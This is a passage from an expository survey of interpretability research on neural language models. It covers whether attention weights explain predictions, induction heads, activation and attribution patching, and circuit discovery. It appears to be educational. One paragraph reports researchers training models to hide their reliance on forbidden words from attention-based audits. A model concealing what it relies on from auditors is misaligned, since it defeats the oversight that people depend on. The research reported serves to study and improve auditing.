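To deal with this redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed vectors in ranked order until the prediction changed, so a better ranking needed fewer removals. They compared ranking by the attention weights with ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words), the gradient ranking was better on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it was worse on. Without an encoder, the attention ranking did about as well or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace found.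 Both studies are therefore stronger evidence against reading attention over *mixed* vectors as importance than against reading attention that way in general.

### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the adversarial ones. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights for each text separately, without using those parameters. An average film review has 179 words, and the new weights had to match only a single output, so it is unsurprising that they found alternatives. They had also not shown that any actual model would produce such weights.

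Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One replaces the learned weights with equal weights for all words. If the model performs just as well, the learned weights contributed little, and the dataset can't be used to settle the question. On two news datasets, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both datasets.

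Another test retrains the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. They varied widely for records without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights there look less unusual. This doesn't fully establish attention as an explanation, however, because the test doesn't show whether the eight models rely on different words or the weights don't matter much.

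The other two tests are more informative. In one, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial model to give the same outputs as the original while using different attention weights across the whole dataset. The adversarial models matched the originals' F1 scores, and their outputs differed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of attention weights was 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. The adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for single texts were more extreme than a consistent model could match, but the core of their finding held.

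The remaining test gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately and has to average the words with the weights it receives. The table shows its F1 scores. (The adversarial models here had even more divergent weights.)

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
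| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned itself, and in three of four cases the adversarial weights were far worse. So trained attention does pick out words that are informative about the label. But like a probe's result, this shows only that *another* model can use the information. A person's highlights of the informative words in each review would presumably pass the test too, but they would not show how the recurrent model reached its prediction.

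### Plausible or faithful

Much of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to people and *faithful* if it reflects what the model computed. Jain and Wallace wanted faithfulness, so they saw two incompatible heat maps for one prediction as a serious problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so a second heat map doesn't make the first one false. If plausibility is enough, the right test is to ask people, which neither paper did. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that, if plausibility isn't enough, their adversarial models should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction.

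A plausible explanation is not enough to check whether a model can be trusted. Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them. An auditor who used attention to check whether such a model considered a person's gender would get a convincing but false answer.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why a developer who wants to know which words mattered to a prediction would use attention, when saliency methods are designed for that purpose. Saliency methods follow the computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along the way, where the vectors may already be mixed. Computing a gradient takes one extra backward pass and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that people judged attention by comparing it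 with gradients when they could have used the gradients instead.

This argument is strong on the purpose of the two tools but weaker on their quality. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular saliency method, and they note that some are unreliable and that a list of word scores explains very little about a nonlinear model. They also leave room for studying what attention *does* inside a model. The classifiers in the dispute were a poor choice for that, since Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues had found that random weights hardly affect text classification, while equal weights badly damage a translation model.

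### Following attention through several layers

In a transformer, the mixing problem gets worse with depth. By the upper layers, the vector at the position of "cabinets" may hold mostly information from other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input. Their method, *attention rollout*, first accounts for the residual stream by giving half the weight to a token's old vector and half to the attention output:

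A = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 × identity

It then multiplies these matrices across all layers, which amounts to multiplying the weights along each path from a token back to the input and adding the products.

In "the key to the cabinets", a model must choose a singular or plural verb at the final position. Suppose that in layer 1, "cabinets" puts all its attention on "key", and the final position puts all its attention on itself. In layer 2, the final position puts all its attention on "cabinets". From the layer 2 weights alone, the model would appear to have used the wrong noun. Rollout assigns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to "key", another 0.25 to "cabinets" and 0.5 to the final position itself. A variant, *attention flow*, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path carries as much as its narrowest pipe, so "key" gets 0.5 here.

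Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer trained to choose between singular and plural verbs. In the last layer, the rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But on a version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, the correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 to 0.14 for rollout and flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also argues that the evaluation had no benchmark independent of the network, and offers a method that gives different maps for different classes.

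Rollout averages the heads of each layer, ignores the MLPs, and assumes that attention moves every vector unchanged, which is the easiest of these simplifications to test.

### The size of what a head moves

Before averaging, a head transforms each token's vector *x* into another vector f(x), which can be long or short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured

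contribution = attention weight × length of f(x)

An attention weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3. A heat map of the weights would show the first as larger, even though the second contributes over three times as much.

Clark and colleagues found that many heads in BERT put very large weights on the separator token, a marker between passages of text that has no meaning of its own, yet changing these weights hardly affected the model's predictions. They guessed that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to do. Kobayashi and colleagues explained the small effect by confirming that the vectors moved from separators are small. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two nearly cancel.

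BERT also seems to discount common words in this way. Rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank. For attention weight, the correlation with frequency rank was just 0.06, so someone looking only at weights would miss the effect. In a German–English translation model, the new measure matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

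Length is still a rough measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector has no effect if later layers don't use its direction.

### Heads with a job, and heads to spare

Other researchers used attention weights to study the heads instead of the predictions. Clark and colleagues found that BERT, without being trained to do so, had developed heads that link verbs to their direct objects, nouns to their determiners, or expressions to earlier mentions of the same thing. For several of these relations, the word the head attended to most was the correct one more than 75% of the time.

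Elena Voita and colleagues (2019) looked for specialized heads in translation models and then removed as many heads as they could. They found that some heads attend to a neighbouring position, some follow a particular grammatical relation, and some attend to the rarest words in a sentence. In an English–Russian model, they removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality. The specialized heads were mostly the last to be removed.

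Paul Michel and colleagues (2019) removed heads from trained models without further training. They could remove about 20% of a translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped noticeably. Their result may differ from Voita's partly because Voita's group kept training the model while pruning it, so the remaining heads could take over work from the removed ones. Pruning therefore shows how many heads a model needs, which may be fewer than it was using.

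Even an obvious attention pattern doesn't show what information the head moves. A head that attends from a verb to its object could be moving the object's meaning, its grammatical number, or nothing that matters.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues answered this question from the weights, at least for small models without MLPs. Each head has four matrices, which transformers use to compute queries, keys, values and outputs. They only ever act in two pairs:

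score for token i attending to token j = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

vector that the head moves from token j = (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The first product, the *QK circuit*, determines where the head attends. The second, the *OV circuit*, determines what it copies from there and how this affects the prediction. (Kobayashi's f(x) is the vector that the OV circuit produces, and Elhage and colleagues used a similar weighting in their own diagrams.)

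In a transformer with a single attention layer, each attention head's two weight products can be expanded into tables over the vocabulary. One table shows which tokens attend to which, and the other shows which next tokens become more likely when a given token is attended to. In most heads, the second table mainly showed copying, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next.

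The tables also revealed a kind of error. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever a word attends to "keep". Since the OV circuit doesn't depend on which word is attending, the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. Nobody could have predicted them from an attention map, which shows only that "in" attends to "keep".

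With two or more layers, heads can also *compose*, meaning that an earlier head's output can change a later head's queries, keys or values. When it changes the values, the pair acts like one combined head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. Rollout computes the same kind of product, but after averaging the heads and without accounting for what information they move. When an earlier head changes the queries or keys, it affects where the later head attends, and rollout can't capture this because it takes the attention weights as given.

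### The induction head

The most important case of composition in the two-layer models was the *induction head*, which lets a model continue a sequence that has occurred before. Given "A B … A", it predicts B. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for instance, it helps predict the later pieces of "Dursley" once the name has appeared. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers.

1. At B, a *previous-token head* in the first layer attends to A and adds information to B's vector that amounts to "the token before me was A".
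2. At the second A, the induction head in the second layer forms a query from A. The keys in this layer depend on what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is B, the token that came after A.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies B, which makes B more likely as the next token.

A single layer can't do this because its heads compute each attention score from only the two tokens involved. The score between the second A and B can't depend on what came before B unless a head in an earlier layer has added that information at B's position.

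Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The matrices also had the properties that matching and copying require. A software bug had hidden some composition in the original analysis. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to several recent tokens, so the two-head explanation is slightly simplified.

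An induction head's attention map correctly shows that the model attended to B and predicted that B would recur, but it misleadingly shows no weight on the first A, even though the match depends on it. Gradients can miss the first A as well. If the head is putting nearly all its attention on B, a small change to B's key barely changes the weight, so little credit passes back to the first A. This is another case of the saturation problem, and a reason not to rely on plain gradients in place of attention. Replacing the first A with another word would reveal its importance, since the match would then fail.

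### Do induction heads explain learning from context?

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed something much broader: that induction heads account for *most* of a large model's ability to learn from its context. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th:

in-context learning = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

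"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers during training and measured how much better each model predicted tokens late in its context than earlier ones. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads.

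This is only a correlation, so the group changed the architecture to let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key. This change makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then did learn from context, and deeper models began to do so earlier.

They also ablated heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Ablating most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning, partly because of how it was measured. If the damage makes the model worse at ordinary prediction, context can help more, so the difference between early and late tokens grows.

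Olsson and colleagues emphasize that the evidence is much weaker for large models. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that continue repeated random tokens and also do something more abstract. One attended to the next word of the same sentence in another language. Another sorted invented phrases by pattern and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right kind. These cases make the broader claim plausible, but a few selected heads can't show how much of in-context learning such heads provide. The measure is also general, so a model could improve at predicting late tokens without getting better at learning a new task from examples.

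Later work has supported the claim that induction heads form suddenly more than claims about how much they contribute to in-context learning. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes small transformers trained on artificial sequences in which each token depends on the one before. The transformers first predicted from the frequencies of single tokens in the context, then switched rapidly to using the correct statistics of pairs. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) considered the evidence for induction heads robust, but noted that researchers still knew relatively little about how they form and how varied they are.

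### What this settles in the 2019 dispute

Elhage and colleagues discuss the dispute directly. In their small models, an attention pattern is easy to interpret when a head acts alone but misleading when heads compose. Researchers can therefore check each head separately instead of seeking one yes-or-no answer about attention.

The split between QK and OV circuits also helps explain the adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found. If a head would copy nearly the same vector from two tokens, moving attention between them barely changes the head's output. The heat map can still change completely, because it shows only where the head attends, not what it copies.

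But this analysis hasn't been extended to a whole model of practical size, and it leaves out the MLPs, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. It also doesn't turn attention into a score for how responsible each word is, which is what Jain and Wallace were testing for, and it doesn't show whether heat maps help the people who look at them. Someone who wants to know whether a large model relied on a particular word still has to change the word, or the activations it produces, and run the model again.

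## Causal interventions: how circuit-finding in language models took shape

Changing a word shows whether a model relied on it, but not which parts of the model did the work. To find those parts, researchers change an activation partway through the computation, let the later layers run and watch the output. Ablation sets the activation to zero, and amnesic probing erases one property from it. *Activation patching* replaces it with the activation that the same component had on a different input:

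effect = output on input A with the component's activation from input B − output on input A

For example, researchers can run a model on "The nurse said that" while setting one neuron to the value it had for "The man said that". If "he" becomes more likely, the neuron carries information that later layers use to predict the pronoun.

The replacement activation is at least a value that the model produces on some real input, which may not be true of zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on an activation's usual level. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise suggests that, for neural networks, considering only values that arise in the model may be more natural.

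*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted a method that statisticians had been developing since the early 1990s. People often credit activation patching to work from 2022, either Wang's paper or *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), but both groups credit Vig and colleagues. One likely reason for the misattribution is that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, as Saphra and Wiegreffe observe. Even earlier, in 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had intervened on a recurrent language model, using probes to adjust its activations, which improved its subject–verb agreement.

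### Gender bias in GPT-2

Causal mediation analysis splits an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that doesn't. A drug might act on a disease directly, but it might also cause headaches, and the aspirin that patients take for them might affect the disease too. Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models, with a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate step instead of the aspirin.

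They measured bias as a ratio of probabilities:

y = p(he) / p(she)

In one example, a model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, so y, the ratio of the two, was 0.14. For "The man said that", y was 13.1. The *total effect* of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in y, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Changing the word but holding the neuron at its "nurse" value gave the *direct effect*. Keeping "nurse" in the sentence but giving the neuron its "man" value gave the *indirect effect*. People now call this last measurement activation patching.

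The group used 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. Patching 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

To study attention heads, they patched the attention weights on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared a stereotypical continuation ("was caring") with another ("was screaming"). Patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so this result doesn't show that they are irrelevant.

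The separate effects of all the neurons add up to 4.0, but patching them together has an effect of 112.3, so patching one neuron at a time would have missed most of the joint effect. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons act in synergy, though part of the gap may come from measuring a ratio. If 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 5%, their separate effects add up to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by 131.5, an effect of 130.5. For the heads, the sum of the separate effects was within 12% of the joint effect.

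### Predicting the result of a swap

A large indirect effect shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used patching, which they called an *interchange intervention*, to test whether a model implements a specific algorithm. They predicted what the output should change to, rather than only measuring how much it changed.

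The follow-up, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network first computes x + y and stores the sum at some location, then adds z. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at that location with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be

(4 + 5) + 3 = 12

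instead of 6. If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs, the location represents x + y and the network uses it as the algorithm does.

The 2020 study tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers". Without "not" in either sentence, the second entails the first. A simple algorithm solves the task by working out which word is more general and reversing the answer if "not" is present. If BERT stores the relation between the words at one location, replacing it there with the opposite relation should flip BERT's answer.

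Geiger's group made one swap for every pair of examples, about 7 million in all, at the most promising of 36 locations. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which the swaps had the predicted results. If the swaps' effects were random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below 10⁻⁸. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but even the largest group contains less than 4% of the 2,678 examples. Larger groups may exist, because the search was not exhaustive and covered only one location in full.

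The 2021 study used harder sentences, with words such as "every", "some" and "no". BERT was 88% accurate and a recurrent network was 46% accurate. For almost every step of the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues found a sizeable subset of 1,000 examples on which BERT behaved as predicted. The subsets for the recurrent network were much smaller. They chose these subsets after seeing the results, so the algorithm explains BERT's behaviour only on those inputs.

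The study also compared swaps with older methods. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. To show how this can happen, the group built a network in which one neuron holds x + y but has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe could read the sum perfectly from this neuron, even though swapping the neuron's value would not change the network's output.

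Saliency scores have a different limitation, in that neurons that compute different things can get the same score. When another small network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, one neuron holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Integrated gradients, a saliency method, assigns 7 to both. Swapping a neuron's value between runs on different inputs can tell them apart, since only the first neuron depends on the first two inputs.

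These swaps exchange whole lists of activations, but a concept may occupy only part of a list. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore includes a generalized swap for variables spread over several neurons. A researcher can then swap values along a direction, much like the directions used in the work on concept vectors.

### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng and colleagues applied mediation analysis to factual knowledge. The group included David Bau, who had led the work on network dissection, and Yonatan Belinkov, one of Vig's co-authors. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, *causal tracing*, uses three runs of the model.

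1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, and measure how far the probability recovers.

This reverses Vig's experiment by repairing a damaged run instead of altering an intact one. Adding this noise is also less natural than changing a word. The noise is three times as large as the usual variation in word vectors, so the model would never receive such an input in practice.

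Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

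To check the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring an activation in an earlier layer. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that these layers work through the MLPs above them. The group proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve the model's stored information about a subject, and that attention later carries it to the end of the prompt.

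They tested the proposal by editing a fact in a single MLP layer, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one of the layer's weight matrices, W, as a memory that turns a key *k* (the subject) into a value *v* (what the model recalls about it). In simplified form, the edit is

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

where k* is the key for the Space Needle and v* is a value that makes the model answer "Paris". Multiplying the new W by k* gives exactly v*, while any key at right angles to k* gives the same result as before. The full version also takes account of how keys are distributed in ordinary text, to limit the damage to other memories.

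On a standard editing test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so a high score is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact in the layer that tracing identified.

### The indirect object circuit

Causal tracing finds important places but doesn't show how they connect. Wang and colleagues worked out the connections for one task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the *indirect object*. They measured the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

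Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head, whereas *path patching* changes only the head's effect along a chosen route, such as straight to the output or into the queries of one later head. Other attention heads along the way keep their original values. Wang and colleagues took the replacement activations from similar sentences with three unrelated names, then worked backwards from the output.

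1. A few late heads strongly raise the score for "Mary" directly. They attend to "Mary" and copy it, so the group called them *name movers*.
2. Four earlier heads affect the name movers' queries. These *S-inhibition heads* reduce attention to "John", the subject.
3. The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repetition of "John". Some attend from the second "John" to the first, while others are induction heads that work together with previous-token heads.

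The heads that detect the repetition mainly pass on the *position* of the first "John", and the name itself matters less. The group showed this by patching in activations from sentences that differed only in the position or only in the name. The induction heads thus serve a different function from the one Elhage and colleagues had described, which was predicting the next token of a repeated sequence.

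The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with their average activations, the logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. They used the term *faithfulness* for how closely a circuit matches the full model's performance.

Faithfulness turned out to be an unreliable guide. Removing all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The group added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether performance falls equally in both. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was more faithful than the full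 circuit, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but it failed the completeness test more easily.

The researchers used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model answers by picking the name that occurs only once, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

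### Reading weights and running experiments

Olah and colleagues had found circuits differently, using feature visualization and example images to work out what neurons detect, then reading the weights between them. In the first article of their series, they set out to explain neurons "in terms of their weights" (quoted in Saphra and Wiegreffe). Their vision circuits connect features, whereas Wang's circuit connects whole attention heads, each of which may do several things.

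Weights are harder to interpret in a transformer because every head can pass information to every head in a later layer. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs, and each pair can interact through queries, keys or values. The interactions that matter vary from sentence to sentence. Patching ranks them by their effect on a task, so researchers know which ones to examine.

A patching result applies only to the sentences that the researchers chose, so it is less general than the arc of weights in a curve detector, which applies to every image. In the sentences with an extra "Mary", for example, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior that the original analysis didn't cover.

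Causal interventions and weight analysis work well together. To confirm that name mover heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues applied the heads' weights to many names. The correct name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They lacked time to check the weights of the heads that detect repetition as thoroughly.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalized path patching into a method for stating and testing claims about which paths through a model matter. By then, circuit research on language models relied on a technique from the NLP community.

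### Estimating every patch at once

Each patch takes a separate run of the model. For a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = (activation on input B − activation on input A) × gradient on input A

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It applies the saliency method gradient-times-input to internal activations, with input B as the baseline.

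The formula is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation, and otherwise the error can be large. Suppose a component has activation *a* and the output is tanh(*a*), which rises steeply near *a* = 0 and levels off as the output approaches 1. Moving *a* from 0 to 2 raises the output by 0.96, but the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated rise is 2 × 1 = 2. Moving *a* back from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 0.96, but the gradient at 2 is only 0.07, so the estimated drop is 0.14.

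This is the saturation problem of saliency maps. Overestimates are less harmful than underestimates, because researchers can patch the highest-scoring components to check them but are unlikely to check a component whose estimate is close to zero.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching's gradient estimates can mislead in real models, mostly for queries and keys, because attention weights can saturate, as they do in induction heads. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. DeepLIFT similarly uses the actual change in an activation between two inputs where a gradient would mislead.

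AtP\* also deals with cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the total becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component seems unimportant. To disturb the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results.

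In Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the attention weights, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Correcting for cancellation takes more, because it needs as many backward passes as the model has layers. It recovered a few neurons that the basic method had badly underestimated. The original attribution patching was already better than the other fast methods tested, and AtP\* improved on it.

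### More repairs from the saliency literature

Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the path from one activation to the other instead of using the gradient at one end. *Relevance patching*, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, so it replaces the slope with a ratio, here tanh(a)/a. This ratio is 0.48 at a = 2, and at a = 0 it is defined as its limit, 1.

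| | From 0 to 2 | From 2 to 0 | From 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.96 | −0.96 | −0.20 |
| Attribution patching | 2.00 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.96 | −0.96 | −0.20 |
| Ratio used in relevance patching | 2.00 | −0.96 | −0.48 |

The average gradient is correct in every case, but it takes many backward passes to compute accurately. With ten steps, taking the gradient at the end of each, the estimate for the first column is 0.87. Moving many components along their paths together saves time, but the method then divides their joint effect among them, and each component's share may not match the effect of patching it alone. The ratio needs only one pass. It is exact when the patch sets *a* to zero, but can be far off otherwise.

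According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to score the connections between components, and Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two remedies, relevance patching and integrated gradients, on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the model's components on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the rest to their average activations. On 40 new pairs, relevance patching gave better circuits than integrated gradients in almost all settings, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten. The main exception was sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, where relevance patching did no better.

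Arora and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed so that they need only one backward pass. A component therefore gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads work. This could be a serious limitation, although relevance patching scored best of the attribution methods on a broader circuit-finding benchmark.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, kept the gradient calculation unchanged and studied its errors. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, the errors of many components also had the same sign. Their method therefore patches a small sample of components exactly and adds the median error to the estimates for all the others. For instance, if three exact measurements find errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, every other estimate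 goes up by 0.2. The method uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% on three tasks, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The gains were larger for averages over many prompts. A component's error tends to recur across prompts of one task, so Zhang and colleagues could learn a correction from some prompts and apply it to others. On factual questions, the correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75–79%. They project that within a few thousand prompts, it saves as much computing time as its extra measurements take.

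Zhang and colleagues note that a more accurate estimate of each patch's effect doesn't guarantee a more faithful circuit. Each estimate covers a change to one component alone, whereas a circuit involves many components together.

### When exact patches mislead

Even exact measurements of a component's effect can contradict each other if another component does the same job. Suppose the output is max(x, y), where both activations are 1 on input A and 0 on input B. Replacing *x* on input A with its value from B leaves the output at 1, so *x* appears to have no effect. Restoring *x* on input B to its value from A raises the output from 0 to 1, so *x* appears to account for the whole output. For min(x, y), which needs both components, the results are reversed. Meng's group restored activations and Wang's group replaced them, so their methods could give different results for the same component.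 The choice of input B and of the output measure can also change the result.

It is also unclear how much patching helps people change a model. Meng's group had used successful edits to support their causal tracing results. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues, including Been Kim, edited facts at different layers and found that edits did not work better where tracing had shown a larger effect. The choice of layer predicted success well, and adding the tracing result hardly improved the prediction.

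One possible explanation is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can supply a new answer even if the model normally recalls the fact in another. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing may still correctly show where the model recalls a fact, but a successful edit can't confirm that location.

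In a 2024 reply, Phillip Guo and colleagues distinguished between finding components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, and studying the intermediate steps to find the components that look up the fact. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question's format changed and were harder to undo with further training. Localization can therefore help with editing, but a large patching effect isn't enough to show where to edit.

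## Is the single neuron the right unit of analysis?

Researchers have to decide what counts as a component before they can patch or edit one. Network dissection and the first circuits work used single neurons, while concept vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders use directions in activation space. A simple network can look complicated if researchers divide it into the wrong parts.

### Neurons against random directions

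Christian Szegedy and colleagues raised the problem in 2013, in the paper that also introduced adversarial examples. They recorded a layer's activations φ(x) for many images, chose a direction *v*, and looked at the images with the highest values of

φ(x) · v

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activate single neurons with the images that have the largest activations along random directions. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a neuron, so the group concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations and not in individual neurons.

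Network dissection supported the opposite conclusion, since randomly rotating a layer's axes removed most of its concept detectors. The two results can be reconciled because dissection is a harder test. Images that score highest along any direction tend to have similar activations, and images with similar activations tend to look alike, so a handful of top images will share something even if the direction is arbitrary. Dissection requires a concept from a fixed list to match the neuron's strongest responses across a whole dataset.

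*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with the *principal components* of its activations, the directions along which they vary most. The neurons reflected less of what the network computes and were harder for people to understand. The first result is not very surprising, because no other set of the same number of directions can capture more of the variation. The second is stronger evidence against using neurons as the unit of analysis, at least in AlexNet.

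### Neurons with several meanings

Looking at what activates individual neurons persuaded most circuits researchers that the neuron was the wrong unit of analysis. In InceptionV1, neuron 4e:55 fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When a rater scored that model's neurons for interpretability on a scale that went up to 14, the median score was 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

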